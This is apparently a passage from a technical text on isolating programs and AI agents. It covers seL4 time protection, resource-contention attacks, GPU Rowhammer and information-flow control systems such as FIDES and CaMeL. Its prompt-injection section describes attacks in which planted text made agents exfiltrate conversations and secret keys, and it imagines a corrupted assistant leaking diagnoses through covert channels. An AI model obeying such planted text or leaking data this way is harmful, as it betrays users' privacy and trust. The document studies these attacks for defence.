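In the team's test of the interrupt channel, the receiver had turns of 10 milliseconds. To send a "yes", the sender set a timer that went off about half a millisecond into the receiver's turn. The receiver detected the interruption by measuring uninterrupted runs of about 0.5 and 9.5 milliseconds instead of 10. Once each kernel accepted only its own domain's interrupts, the receiver measured 10 milliseconds every time.

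### The switch between domains

When a timer interrupt ends one domain's turn, the kernel does the following:

1. It takes the kernel lock.
2. It processes the timer tick as usual.
3. It blocks the old domain's interrupts.
4. It switches to the new kernel's stack.
5. It switches to the new domain's program and, with it, to the new copy of the kernel.
6. It releases the lock.
7. It allows the new domain's interrupts.
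8. It flushes the state inside the core.
9. It reads the remaining shared kernel data into the cache.
10. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
11. It sets the timer for the next turn.
12. It restores the new program's stack pointer and lets the program run.

The wait in step 10 is needed because the time a flush takes varies. When a program changes data, the new values may stay in the cache until the processor writes them to memory. A flush has to write them all back, so it takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data. By measuring the gap between its own turns, the next program can then tell how much the last one wrote. This channel carried 1.4 bits per use on the Arm machine and about 8 millibits per use on the x86 machine.

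The kernel therefore waits until 58.8 microseconds after the timer interrupt on x86, or 62.5 on Arm. The wait has to cover the slowest flush, with a margin in case the kernel was already handling another interrupt. With the wait, the x86 estimate fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 millibits, which is what the shuffled data would give without a leak. One of the two Arm estimates was still 210 millibits. This was below the shuffle test's bound of 237 millibits, so the test found no evidence of a leak, but data this noisy could hide a substantial channel.

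Step 9 was less effective than the team thought. While preparing a formal proof, Buckley, Sison and colleagues found that reading data into the cache doesn't put it into a known state, because manufacturers generally don't specify how a processor chooses which cache line to replace (*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, 2023). They expect to manage without this step in their later version of the kernel, where almost all of the shared data belongs to one domain or another and the kernel reads the small remainder in the same order at every switch.

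### Results on x86 and Arm

Ge and colleagues measured six channels between programs that take turns on a core. The table gives millibits per use. The number in brackets is the upper bound from the shuffled data, and an estimate above it indicates a leak.

| Hardware | x86 before | x86 after | Arm before | Arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
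| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The last two kinds of branch-prediction data are the processor's records of where recent jumps led and whether the program took them.

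Most of these reductions are very large. The team concluded that time protection dealt with every channel on Arm, but the branch-target result supports this only weakly, because the estimate rises from 7.5 to 62.2 millibits with the defence on. The rise appears to be noise, since 62.2 is below the bound of 73.5, but in that case the test couldn't have detected the original 7.5-millibit channel if it was still there.

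On x86, time protection cut the L2 channel's capacity by 98% but did not close it. If each use takes 2 milliseconds, as in the shared-kernel experiment, the remaining capacity is still about 25 bits a second. Emptying every cache and turning off the prefetcher closed the channel.

Emptying every cache is expensive, however:

| Cost | x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing the L1 caches, including the slowdown afterwards | 27 µs | 45 µs |
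| Flushing all caches, including the slowdown afterwards | 520 µs | 1,150 µs |
| Domain switch without protection | 0.2 to 0.5 µs | 0.7 to 1.6 µs |
| Domain switch with time protection, before padding | 30 µs | 27 to 31 µs |
| Domain switch with a full flush | 271 µs | 414 µs |

With turns of 10 milliseconds, the padded switch on x86 takes about 0.6% of the time. Losing part of the cache can slow a program more. The *ocean* benchmark ran 5.5% slower with half the cache, but only 0.4% slower with three quarters. Some programs ran faster than before because the attacking program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

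Most of the time spent flushing on x86 goes to a workaround. The machine had no usable instruction for emptying only the L1 caches, so the kernel read through a buffer as large as the data cache and followed a chain of jumps as large as the instruction cache. This works only if the processor replaces old cache lines the way the team assumed, and Intel doesn't document its replacement policy.

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, therefore changed the processor. They added an instruction named fence.t to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core, and tried three versions of it. The first flushes the caches and branch predictors that attackers are known to use. The second also clears smaller components that the team found by inspecting the design, such as the random number generator that helps choose which cache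 line to replace.

The third version, Microreset, clears everything inside the core except a short list of things programs need to keep, such as the contents of their registers. This was the most effective version. It also avoids relying on a complete list of shared resources, because the processor clears a forgotten component by default. The instruction doesn't finish until a set time after the timer interrupt, so it includes the padding. At a thousand switches a second on a 1 GHz processor, it takes 0.3% or 2.1% of the time, depending on how the data cache handles writes, and it adds 0.13% to the chip area. According to Ge and colleagues' project page, a RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the official standard.

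### How far the proof had got by September 2026

Measurements can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, so the seL4 researchers want a proof. The 2013 proof covers only storage channels. It is hard to extend it to timing channels by modeling every memory access and how long it takes, because modern processors reorder accesses in ways that manufacturers don't specify.

Buckley and colleagues avoid this by tracking a set of "touched addresses", which contains every address the kernel might access while working for a domain. The set can include addresses the kernel never accesses. If the whole set lies within that domain's own part of memory, no order of accesses can leave a trace in another domain's part of the cache. The flush and the padding handle the hardware that the domains take turns using.

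They prove that a system with time protection keeps its domains' secrets if the kernel's accesses stay within the right partition, the kernel switches domains correctly, the hardware behaves as specified, and the original system was already secure with the touched addresses included. Someone must still prove that seL4 meets the conditions for the kernel.

Sison (2026) divided the remaining work into five stages in *Where are we with Time Protection*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in Vancouver. The first three stages assume that the domains don't communicate at all.

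| Stage | Task | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prove time protection for the abstract description of seL4 | Proof in progress |
| B | Extend the proof that the C code matches this description | Early work, continuing from a student thesis |
| C | Prove time protection for the C code | Not finished, since it relies on A and B |
| D | Build one-way communication without timing leaks | Copying works, and a version with hardware support is in progress |
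| E | Prove that this communication has no timing leaks | Next step |

None of the five stages is complete, but the project has finished a formal definition of time protection, the conditional theorem, and working versions of the mechanisms on Arm, x86 and RISC-V. The delay is partly technical, but the project was also on hold after its Australian funding ran out, and restarted with German funding in 2025.

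In the first attempt at stage A, the model added an object's addresses to its set of touched addresses whenever the kernel looked at the object. The attempt failed because this made even reads change the model's state, and many of seL4's existing proofs rely on reads changing nothing. Buckley and colleagues tried to rescue these proofs by showing that they didn't depend on the set, but by Sison's count, more than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired the first ones. The more detailed models of the kernel also touch addresses that the abstract one doesn't mention, which would have caused further breakages.

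The new approach fixes the allowed set of addresses in advance. The team then proves that the kernel's references to objects never point outside that set, and uses the result to show that checks on the C code's accesses will always pass. A read no longer changes the model. Sison reports that this removed the main cause of the breakages.

### One-way communication

The clinic doesn't want complete isolation, because the assistant needs the bulletin. Delivering it on a read-only page opens a timing channel, even though the capability graph made this look safe. As with the shared pages in KeyKOS, the optimiser can time its own reads of the page to find out whether the assistant has read it. The assistant's reads affect each cache line separately, so a corrupted assistant could send a message by choosing which parts of the bulletin to read.

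Sison compares several ways to prevent this on seL4. In one, the two programs have separate pages, and the kernel copies the data from one to the other when it switches domains. Measurements showed no remaining channel, but copying adds an overhead of about 19 to 34% per page. The clinic could easily accept this for a short bulletin that changes a few times a day, but it would matter more for programs that exchange large amounts of data.

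The system could instead reserve some colours for shared pages, but this wastes cache, because a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. The kernel must also reset the shared part of the cache at each switch. If it does this by reading in other data, information still leaks when the shared buffer is large, because the processor replaces cache lines in a seemingly random order. Sison's group is therefore working with a RISC-V system whose cache hardware can flush one partition at a time, and the group is adding the necessary padding.

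Simple notifications, which tell another program that something has happened, can also leak information from the receiver to the sender. To deliver one, the kernel writes to the receiver's memory, and the sender can measure how long this takes, which depends on what the receiver has been doing. A fixed delay isn't enough, because the kernel's memory accesses during delivery also leave traces in the sender's L1 cache.

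### Where time protection stops

Time protection can't confine two programs that run at the same time on different cores and share the memory bus. Neither flushing nor colouring affects how busy the bus is. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that only one domain runs at a time. Intel processors can limit how much of the bus each core uses, but only approximately, so one program could still signal to the other. Gray's fixed turns would close the channel on hardware that supported them. Until the clinic has such hardware, it would have to let the assistant and the optimiser take turns on the whole processor, or run them on separate servers.

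Ge and colleagues don't try to stop covert channels in a public cloud, because tenants' virtual machines can communicate with the outside world and a malicious program in one of them has easier ways to send out a secret. Time protection still helps there against side channels, as the GnuPG test showed. The same applies to the clinic's assistant if it can send email. Closing its cache channels would protect an honest assistant from a spying optimiser, but a corrupted assistant could still send secrets out by email.

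The remaining limit is hardware that manufacturers don't document, or that the operating system can't reset. Processors predict what a program will do next and run ahead on that prediction. If it was wrong, they discard the results, but traces stay in the cache. The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, used these traces to make non-malicious programs leak data. Researchers keep finding new versions. FLOP, disclosed in January 2025, exploits recent Apple processors that guess what value a memory read will return before the data arrives. A malicious web page could use wrong guesses to read private data from other sites.

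In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which affects several generations of AMD processors and some from Intel. A virtual machine could train the branch predictor, and its training still affected the processor after it switched to the host program that manages the virtual machine. This let the virtual machine extract secrets from that program's memory. Linux developers responded by flushing the branch predictor at that switch, an instance of the first requirement for time protection.

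## Limit the harm one program does by using up shared resources

A program can harm another by using up hardware they share, even if it sends and learns nothing. If the optimiser keeps the clinic's disk busy, patient records load slowly, and the assistant skips any that take more than two seconds to load. The optimiser can do this with only the right to use the disk for its own files, and no capability to the assistant or the records.

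Noninterference would rule out this effect and all others, but the clinic can accept a weaker guarantee. The optimiser may sometimes slow the assistant a little, as long as the assistant's work still finishes on time whatever the optimiser does.

### Which resources programs can take from each other

Varadarajan, Kooburat and colleagues (2012), in *Resource-Freeing Attacks*, measured how much virtual machines slow each other down under Xen, a common hypervisor. In one setup, two machines ran on separate cores that shared a cache:

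| What the program mostly does | Worst neighbour | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates | None with a significant effect | None |
| Serves web pages | Another web server | 198% |
| Reads from random places on the disk | A program doing the same | 461% |
| Reads from random places in memory | A program reading from random places on the disk | 17% |
| Reads data that just fits in the cache | A program doing the same, or one reading widely in memory | 566% |

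Two programs that mainly did calculations didn't slow each other down, even on a single core, because Xen limited each virtual machine to 40% of a processor. It set no such limits on use of the disk or the cache. Programs that mainly use different resources can also slow each other down. The web server made the cache-bound program take 448% longer, partly because serving pages pushes other data out of the cache.

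### From a busy disk to a skipped patient

Suppose the clinic's disk needs 0.1 seconds on average to serve a request. A request may also have to wait for others, and the queue gets longer as the disk gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, their service times vary exponentially around the average, and the disk serves them in order of arrival. If S is the average service time and ρ is the share of the time that the disk is busy, then:

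```
average response time            = S / (1 − ρ)
chance of taking longer than t   = e^(−t(1 − ρ)/S)
```

The clinic's own work, including the assistant's, keeps the disk busy 10% of the time. The optimiser adds 40% at first, then gradually doubles that to 80%.

| Total load | Average response | Records that take over 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 seconds | 1 in 22,000 |
| 60% | 0.25 seconds | 1 in 3,000 |
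| 70% | 0.33 seconds | 1 in 400 |
| 80% | 0.50 seconds | 1 in 55 |
| 90% | 1.00 second | 1 in 7 |

The average response takes five times as long, but a skipped record becomes about 3,000 times more likely. If the assistant loads 200 records a day, it goes from skipping one every 110 days to skipping 27 a day. An administrator who checks only the average response time would see one second, well within the limit.

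When the assistant skips a record, it judges the patient without her history. A woman with chest pain and a known heart condition might then get a routine appointment next week instead of an urgent one today. Patients with long histories are more likely to have their records skipped. At 90% load, a record that needs half a second of disk time misses the deadline about 20% of the time, compared with 12% for a very short one. The clinic can reduce the harm by having the assistant refer patients to a nurse when it skips their records. The optimiser would then add to the nurse's work, but it couldn't make the assistant decide without the record.

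Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, and their tasks depend on different resources. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes tests that replayed recorded model outputs while running the agents' tools at increasing request rates. Response times rose with the request rate. A task that searched a local index ran short of processor time at one request a second, while a coding task that wrote many files was limited mainly by the disk. The clinic therefore has to measure which resource its assistant runs out of first.

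### Slowing a neighbour for profit

The optimiser gains nothing from the skipped records, but a program can sometimes speed itself up by giving a neighbour more work. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a resource-freeing attack. The attacker makes the neighbour hit a limit on one resource, so that the neighbour uses less of another resource that the attacker wants.

In a simple case, two web servers shared a network connection equally. The researchers sent one server requests for pages that took a lot of computing to produce. That server ran out of processor time and sent less data, and the other server's share of the network rose from 50% to 85%.

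The main experiment freed up the cache for an attacker's program running on the same machine as a web server. Xen let the server interrupt the program whenever a request arrived, and each interruption replaced some of the program's cached data. A helper on another computer sent the server a few requests that needed heavy computing. These used up the server's processor allowance, so it could no longer interrupt the program and had to wait for its next turn. The program could then run for longer with its data still in the cache, and the server had less time for its real visitors. In one test, the server handled only 1,995 of the 3,000 requests that visitors sent each second.

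In the laboratory, the attack improved a cache-heavy test program's performance by up to 60%, or up to 212% when both virtual machines had to share one core. On Amazon's EC2 cloud, the gain averaged 6% across nine physical machines and reached 13% on one. More typical programs gained less, and some ran slower on some of the EC2 machines. The attacker also needs to share a physical machine with a server that accepts resource-intensive requests from strangers. Cloud hardware has changed since 2012, so these percentages may not apply today. The attack required few resources, since the helper used only 15 kilobits a second, and it was hard to detect because the helper's requests were legitimate.

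The clinic's assistant also accepts work from a stranger, because it reads the bulletin. A very long bulletin could keep the assistant busy and leave the disk free for the optimiser.

Later work found that limits on each program don't help if the system attributes resource use to the wrong program. *Houdini's Escape* describes experiments with Linux containers, which separate programs that share one operating system. Even with several limits in force, a hostile container could use large amounts of processor time or disk access that didn't count against its limits. It could slow down other containers and gain resources for itself, including through resource-freeing attacks.

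### AI agents that share an account

Online services limit how many requests a customer may send, so agents that share an account can use up each other's allowance. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident with 11 coding agents that shared one access key. Three failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens (the pieces of text by which such services measure use). The service had enough capacity to handle all 11 one after another. The other eight finished because they happened to spread out their requests.

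Agyemang and colleagues then ran simulated agents against a simulated service. No agents failed when there were five, but between 72% and 100% failed when there were ten or more. A scheduling program between the agents and the service cut the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. These rates depend heavily on the simulated agents, which gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Limiting simultaneous requests still left 82% failing in a rerun of the accident, and automatic retries made the biggest difference. An agent that waits and tries again would be affected much less by the same contention, though it could still miss a deadline.

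Contention may also affect agents after it ends. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests in which a shared service recovered and agents had to decide whether to use it again. In most versions of one test, groups completed only about two of eight possible jobs, almost all of them at the alternative service. If agents generally behave like this, an outside party could steer them away from a service by briefly overloading it.

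### When heavy use changes another program's data

In an attack called Rowhammer, one program's heavy use of memory changes another program's data. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes the charge in every row many times a second. Reading a row makes the charge in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program reads its own rows often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, even though the program has no permission to write there.

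Researchers have known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a discrete graphics card. They found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, and none on two other models.

They used four of these flips against five image-recognition networks whose accuracy was between 57% and 80%. Two of the flips could each reduce a network's accuracy to about 0.1%, roughly the rate of random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Both hit the highest bit of a weight's exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. In the 16-bit format, changing that bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 655. The other two flips hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results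 from 50 attempts per network, but one flip took only eight attempts on average to ruin a network.

The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared the card and error correction was off. Lin and colleagues considered error correction an effective defence, although it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included the same three researchers, showed that error correction wasn't enough. With error correction off, the new attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA card, compared with 16 in the earlier attack.

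Error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but it can miss three. The flips included 387 pairs and 2 triples that error correction could not have repaired. With error correction on, the new attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The attack could also give an ordinary program full control of the system.

Attacks of this last kind change the page tables, which record which memory each program may use. Contention can therefore break the access control that a capability system depends on. The seL4 proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that the hardware works correctly. Limiting processor time wouldn't help much, since the usual turn of 250 milliseconds on a shared graphics card is long enough for an attack. A better defence is to keep different users' data in separate memory banks. NVIDIA offers a way to do this on some cards. The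 2025 paper says it should prevent tampering between users, but doesn't test it.

### Capabilities for storage and time

Xen protected calculating programs from each other by limiting how much processor time each could use. In a capability system, the right to use a resource can itself be a capability. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes such capabilities for both processor time and storage. A KeyKOS program can run only if it holds a capability to a meter, which counts down the program's remaining processor time. When the count reaches zero, the kernel calls another program, which decides whether to refill the meter. Programs get storage from a bank, and whoever controls the bank can take back all the storage it has allocated.

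EROS has similar space banks. Shapiro (2005) explains in *Approaches to storage allocation* that the banks form a tree, and a program can use no more storage than the lowest limit among the banks above it. If a bank with a limit of 2 has a child with a limit of 18, the child can hand out only 2. If a program goes wrong, the user can destroy its bank and recover all the storage at once.

A limit on the optimiser protects the assistant only if their two limits total no more than the disk can hold. On a 100-gigabyte disk, if the assistant's limit is 40 and the optimiser's is 80, the optimiser could leave the assistant only 20. Shapiro thought quotas pointless unless someone knows how much a program needs. He recommended reserving storage for the program that manages the others and letting the rest run without limits, each in a bank the user can destroy. That works on a personal computer, where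 the user notices a problem and deals with it. At the clinic, the assistant might miss several records before anyone notices, so the clinic should find out how much storage the assistant needs and reserve that much.

Time is harder to reserve than storage, because it matters when a program gets it. A KeyKOS meter grants an amount of processor time but doesn't guarantee when the program will receive it. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, added control over timing to seL4. A scheduling context contains a budget C and a period T, and a program that holds one may run for at most C in any stretch of time of length T. With a budget of 2 milliseconds and a period of 10 milliseconds, the optimiser could use at most 20% of a processor core. Only a program with a special capability can set budgets.

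The kernel enforces these upper limits but leaves the system's designer to check that it can honour all of them at once. In the standard fixed-priority scheme, programs that run more often have higher priority, and all of them meet their deadlines if their budgets add up to less than about 69% of the processor. The designer must also know the longest time each task can take.

Scheduling contexts can also prevent the kind of mischarging found in Linux containers. When a program calls a shared server, it can lend the server its own scheduling context, so the server's work counts against the caller's budget. If the budget runs out during a request, the system can abort it so that other callers don't have to wait.

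The strength of the guarantee also depends on the kernel. The release notes for version 16 of seL4 (2026) report a proof that the configuration with scheduling contexts works as specified on 64-bit RISC-V processors. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. Neither proof shows how long the kernel itself takes to run, and that time limits how precisely it can enforce a budget. Researchers calculated an upper bound on this time in 2011, but *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that their method had become unusable by about 2017. Sillitoe is rebuilding it for RISC-V.

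### What a reservation wastes

A reservation has to cover the worst case, which Lyons and colleagues say can be orders of magnitude longer than the typical one. Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSched*, measured the cost of this for AI agents that shared a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. They compared three ways of running 75 tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed | Time | Average memory in use |
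|---|---|---|---|
| Start all tasks at once | 64 | 3,392 seconds | 15% |
| Reserve each task's peak needs | 75 | 6,837 seconds | 13% |
| Delay commands until there is room | 75 | 3,254 seconds | 37% |

Reservation prevented the 11 failures but took more than twice as long as delaying commands. With the delaying scheduler, each agent estimates what a command will need, and the scheduler corrects the estimates using past commands. If memory runs out, the scheduler stops a command and runs it again later. This suits agents that compete for resources by accident, but it doesn't guarantee that a command will finish by a set time. An agent that exaggerated its needs could also delay the others, at least until the scheduler corrected its estimates.

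Dividing processor time is also wasteful. A program that needs 3 milliseconds without a break can't use two separate gaps of 2 milliseconds. Lyons and colleagues therefore argue that programs can't keep passing on parts of their processor time without losing some of it, as they can with memory.

A system can reduce the waste by letting other programs use whatever the reserved program leaves idle. In seL4, less important programs can run in this idle time. But Varadarajan and colleagues point out that sharing idle resources also makes resource-freeing attacks worthwhile, because the attacker gets what the victim stops using. The clinic can still share idle time safely if it bases the assistant's deadlines on the time the assistant is guaranteed. If it bases them on how fast the assistant runs on a quiet day, the optimiser can make the assistant miss them just by becoming busier.

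Space banks limit only storage, and scheduling contexts limit only processor time. With page colouring, memory capabilities can divide up the cache too, but none of these mechanisms limits a program's use of memory bandwidth, disk time, a graphics processor or an online service's quota. For example, when the assistant reads a file, seL4 can count the file server's processor time towards the assistant's limit, but not the time the disk spends on the request.

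The clinic can divide the quota with a proxy like that of Agyemang and colleagues, which gives each agent its own allowance of tokens. If only the proxy holds the access key, and each agent holds a capability to its own account at the proxy, the optimiser can't use up the assistant's share. The simplest solution for the disk is to give the assistant its own.

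## Track where data came from and where it may go

The clinic's assistant has to read patient records and send email, so it holds capabilities for both. It can then email a diagnosis to the wrong person without exceeding either capability. Reserving disk and processor time keeps the assistant on schedule but doesn't prevent this. Information-flow control (IFC) attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to anything a program computes from that data, and checks the label before the result reaches a file, a tool or a person. IFC is only a partial remedy, because it can check only the flows that the system tracks.

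### How labels combine

Most IFC systems build on a scheme that Dorothy Denning published in 1976, in which the labels form a lattice. They have an order, written a ⊑ b when data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Any two labels also have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. (A full lattice has the reverse operation too, called the meet.) If a program computes z from x and y, then:

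```
label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)
```

The simplest confidentiality lattice has public ⊑ secret, so a text that draws on both kinds of data is secret. The simplest integrity lattice has trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a text that draws on both kinds of source is untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the two in FIDES, a system for controlling AI agents:

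```
                 untrusted, secret
                /                 \
      trusted, secret       untrusted, public
                \                 /
                 trusted, public
```

Data may move up along the lines but not down.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels keeps only the names on both lists. Suppose the doctor, the nurse and the receptionist may read the clinic's appointment book, and the doctor, the nurse and the patient may read a record. Only the doctor and the nurse may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data. The join of two integrity labels keeps every name from both lists, since any of these people could have affected the result.

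In this notation, the two Bell-LaPadula rules in Boebert's example become the single condition that the source's label must be ⊑ the destination's. Biba's 1977 model applies the same idea to trust, so that data from a less trusted source can't influence an action that needs more trusted inputs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks both conditions before an agent calls a tool. The tool must be allowed to receive data at that level of confidentiality, and the data must be at least as trusted as the tool requires.

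### Flows through branches

As in the analysis of source code for covert channels, information can move through a branch as well as through copying:

```
letter := diagnosis

room := 2
if diagnosis = "measles" then room := 4
```

The first line is an explicit flow, and the join rule makes the letter secret. The last line is an implicit flow, because the room number reveals whether the patient has measles.

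A system that assigns labels only when a line runs misses this leak in one of two cases. If the patient has measles, the assignment runs inside a branch that depends on a secret, so the system can mark the room number as secret. If she doesn't, the assignment never runs and the room number stays 2 and public, so anyone who reads it can rule out measles.

SPA avoids this by checking an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. It keeps a program-counter label, which records what the decision to run a step depended on. Inside a branch, this label includes the labels of everything in the condition, and every step in the branch inherits it. SPA checks both branches and rejects the plan if either contains a tool call that the label forbids. Variables created in a branch disappear when the branch ends.

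FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers the copying of secrets, but not what an observer may infer about them from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because noninterference would in effect forbid an agent that has read a secret from calling any tool with a public effect. Under noninterference, the clinic's assistant couldn't book a room after opening a patient's record.

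### Access and use

A capability determines who may use a resource, while a label determines where the results may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws the same distinction between information flow control (IFC) and sandboxes, restricted environments that control only whether an agent has access to information. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) show in *FLOWSH* why controlling access isn't always enough. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but not if the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of permitted sites either allows this leak or blocks harmless requests too.

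Labels work only if every route out of the system passes through a check, so they can't replace access control. Kim and colleagues' system, Flowsh, therefore runs each command in a sandbox whose only network connection leads through a program that checks labels.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, show the two mechanisms in the same programming language. In one case study, an agent can open a file only with a capability, which is an unforgeable value that stands for a directory. The agent can narrow this value to a single file inside the directory and pass it to another agent, but it can't create a capability from a file name. In another case study, a label rises as the agent reads data, and the system blocks writes to any place that requires more trust than the label allows. Whether a write is blocked depends on what the agent has read so far, which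 a capability doesn't record.

### Declassification and endorsement

If the clinic enforced its labels strictly, the assistant couldn't do its job. The time of an appointment depends on how urgent the patient's condition is, so by the join rule the time is as secret as her record, and the receptionist couldn't see it. The bulletin is untrusted, so the assistant couldn't move a patient out of a room that the bulletin lists as closed. The clinic therefore has to declassify appointment times, releasing them despite their secret label, and endorse the room numbers, treating them as trusted.

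These exceptions weaken the guarantee. Without declassification, nothing about a record reaches the receptionist. If appointment times are declassified, information can reach her only through them, but a corrupted assistant could still reveal who has a disease by booking those patients at five past the hour and everyone else at ten past. Checking the labels would confirm that the release was permitted, but not whether it was harmless.

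A narrower exception does less damage. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which trusted code can check a value from untrusted text and release it for one purpose only. A file path from an error log can determine which file the agent opens, but it can't determine which tool the agent uses or mark a change as approved. The system also tracks influence as well as copying, so if untrusted text led the model to choose a tool, the choice counts as untrusted even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the agents completed 231 tasks safely and the system let no unauthorised action through. The checks don't assess the quality of the agent's work.

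Robust declassification also requires that an attacker can't influence a release. FIDES can let an agent send data to someone outside the list of readers if the decision to send it came only from trusted data. A user can tell the agent to email a report to her accountant, but a stranger's message can't make the agent send it.

This rule protects against outsiders but not against the agent itself. In Flowsh's standard policy, an agent that has read only trusted data may send secrets anywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that removing this exception would also catch leaks from a model's own mistakes or from a backdoor, though users would have to approve more harmless actions. Lampson's service is malicious without any outside instruction, so robust declassification wouldn't confine it. The clinic should use the exception only if it trusts the assistant and is worried about the people who write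 to it.

### Prompt injection

Most recent work on IFC for agents aims to stop prompt injection, in which untrusted text, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call, steers an agent's actions. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven real attacks on agents. In one, instructions in a document or on a website entered the stored memories of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. In another, a comment in a code file made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and run `ping`, a network command it could run without approval. The address that `ping` looked up contained the keys, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. In both attacks, the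 agent used only what it had access to.

Labels could block the last step of such attacks, but they are hard to assign to a language model's output. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which inputs affect which outputs, but a model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can reliably tell which sentence affected which word of the answer. The safe rule is to give the output the join of all the labels in the context. After the clinic's assistant has read one patient record and one bulletin, this rule labels everything it writes as secret and untrusted, even a greeting.

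Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to relax this rule in 2024. Their system looks for a smaller part of the context that leads to a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from that part alone. The new answer needs only that part's labels, although the choice of what to remove may depend on the removed text.

CaMeL and FIDES instead divide the work between two models, an approach Simon Willison described in 2023. A planner chooses the actions, normally without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools.

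### How CaMeL and FIDES work

Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's assistant to move Friday's patients out of any room that the bulletin lists as closed. With CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, the request would go through these steps:

1. The planner sees the nurse's request but not the bulletin, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the bulletin. It attaches a record of where the text came from and who may receive it.
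3. The quarantined model extracts the numbers of the closed rooms from the text.
4. The interpreter attaches the bulletin's record to these numbers too.
5. Before the program moves an appointment, the interpreter checks the records on all the inputs against a policy for that tool.

The planner finishes the program before the bulletin is opened, so an instruction hidden in the bulletin can't add a step, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong room numbers.

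The CaMeL paper calls the attached records "capabilities", but they are data labels. Each one describes a value's history and its permitted readers. Unlike a capability in a capability system, it doesn't refer to a resource, and a program can't use it to open a file or call a tool.

Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express rules that comparing lattice labels can't, but that its security then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a dedicated language, because features such as exceptions make it hard to determine where information can flow.

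FIDES doesn't fix the program in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time:

1. The planner begins with a context that is trusted and public, and requests the bulletin.
2. The bulletin would make the context untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have the quarantined model answer a question about it, or read it directly. If it reads the text directly, its context becomes untrusted.
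4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people on its list of readers.

For the nurse's request, the planner might proceed as follows:

```
read_bulletin()                             ->  #b   untrusted text
query_llm("Is room 4 closed?", #b, yes/no)  ->  #c   untrusted, yes or no
inspect(#c)                                 ->  yes
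move_appointment("Friday 10:00", room 2)
```

A strict policy would block the last line, because the planner has received an answer that depends on the bulletin. FIDES can therefore include the answer's format in its label, and a policy may accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. Costa and colleagues reason that untrusted text can then contribute only one bit and is unlikely to carry an instruction. This is a form of endorsement, and one bit can still do harm, since a yes is all that an optimiser needs if its objective favours keeping room 4 empty.

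A person can also endorse a text. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent on top of FIDES that can ask its user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The team didn't let users declassify data in the same way, because whether someone may release private data depends heavily on the situation. On the benchmark AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. The team measured this without attacks and assumed that the user approves every request, so the result doesn't show how often people would endorse a malicious email.

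### Security and lost usefulness

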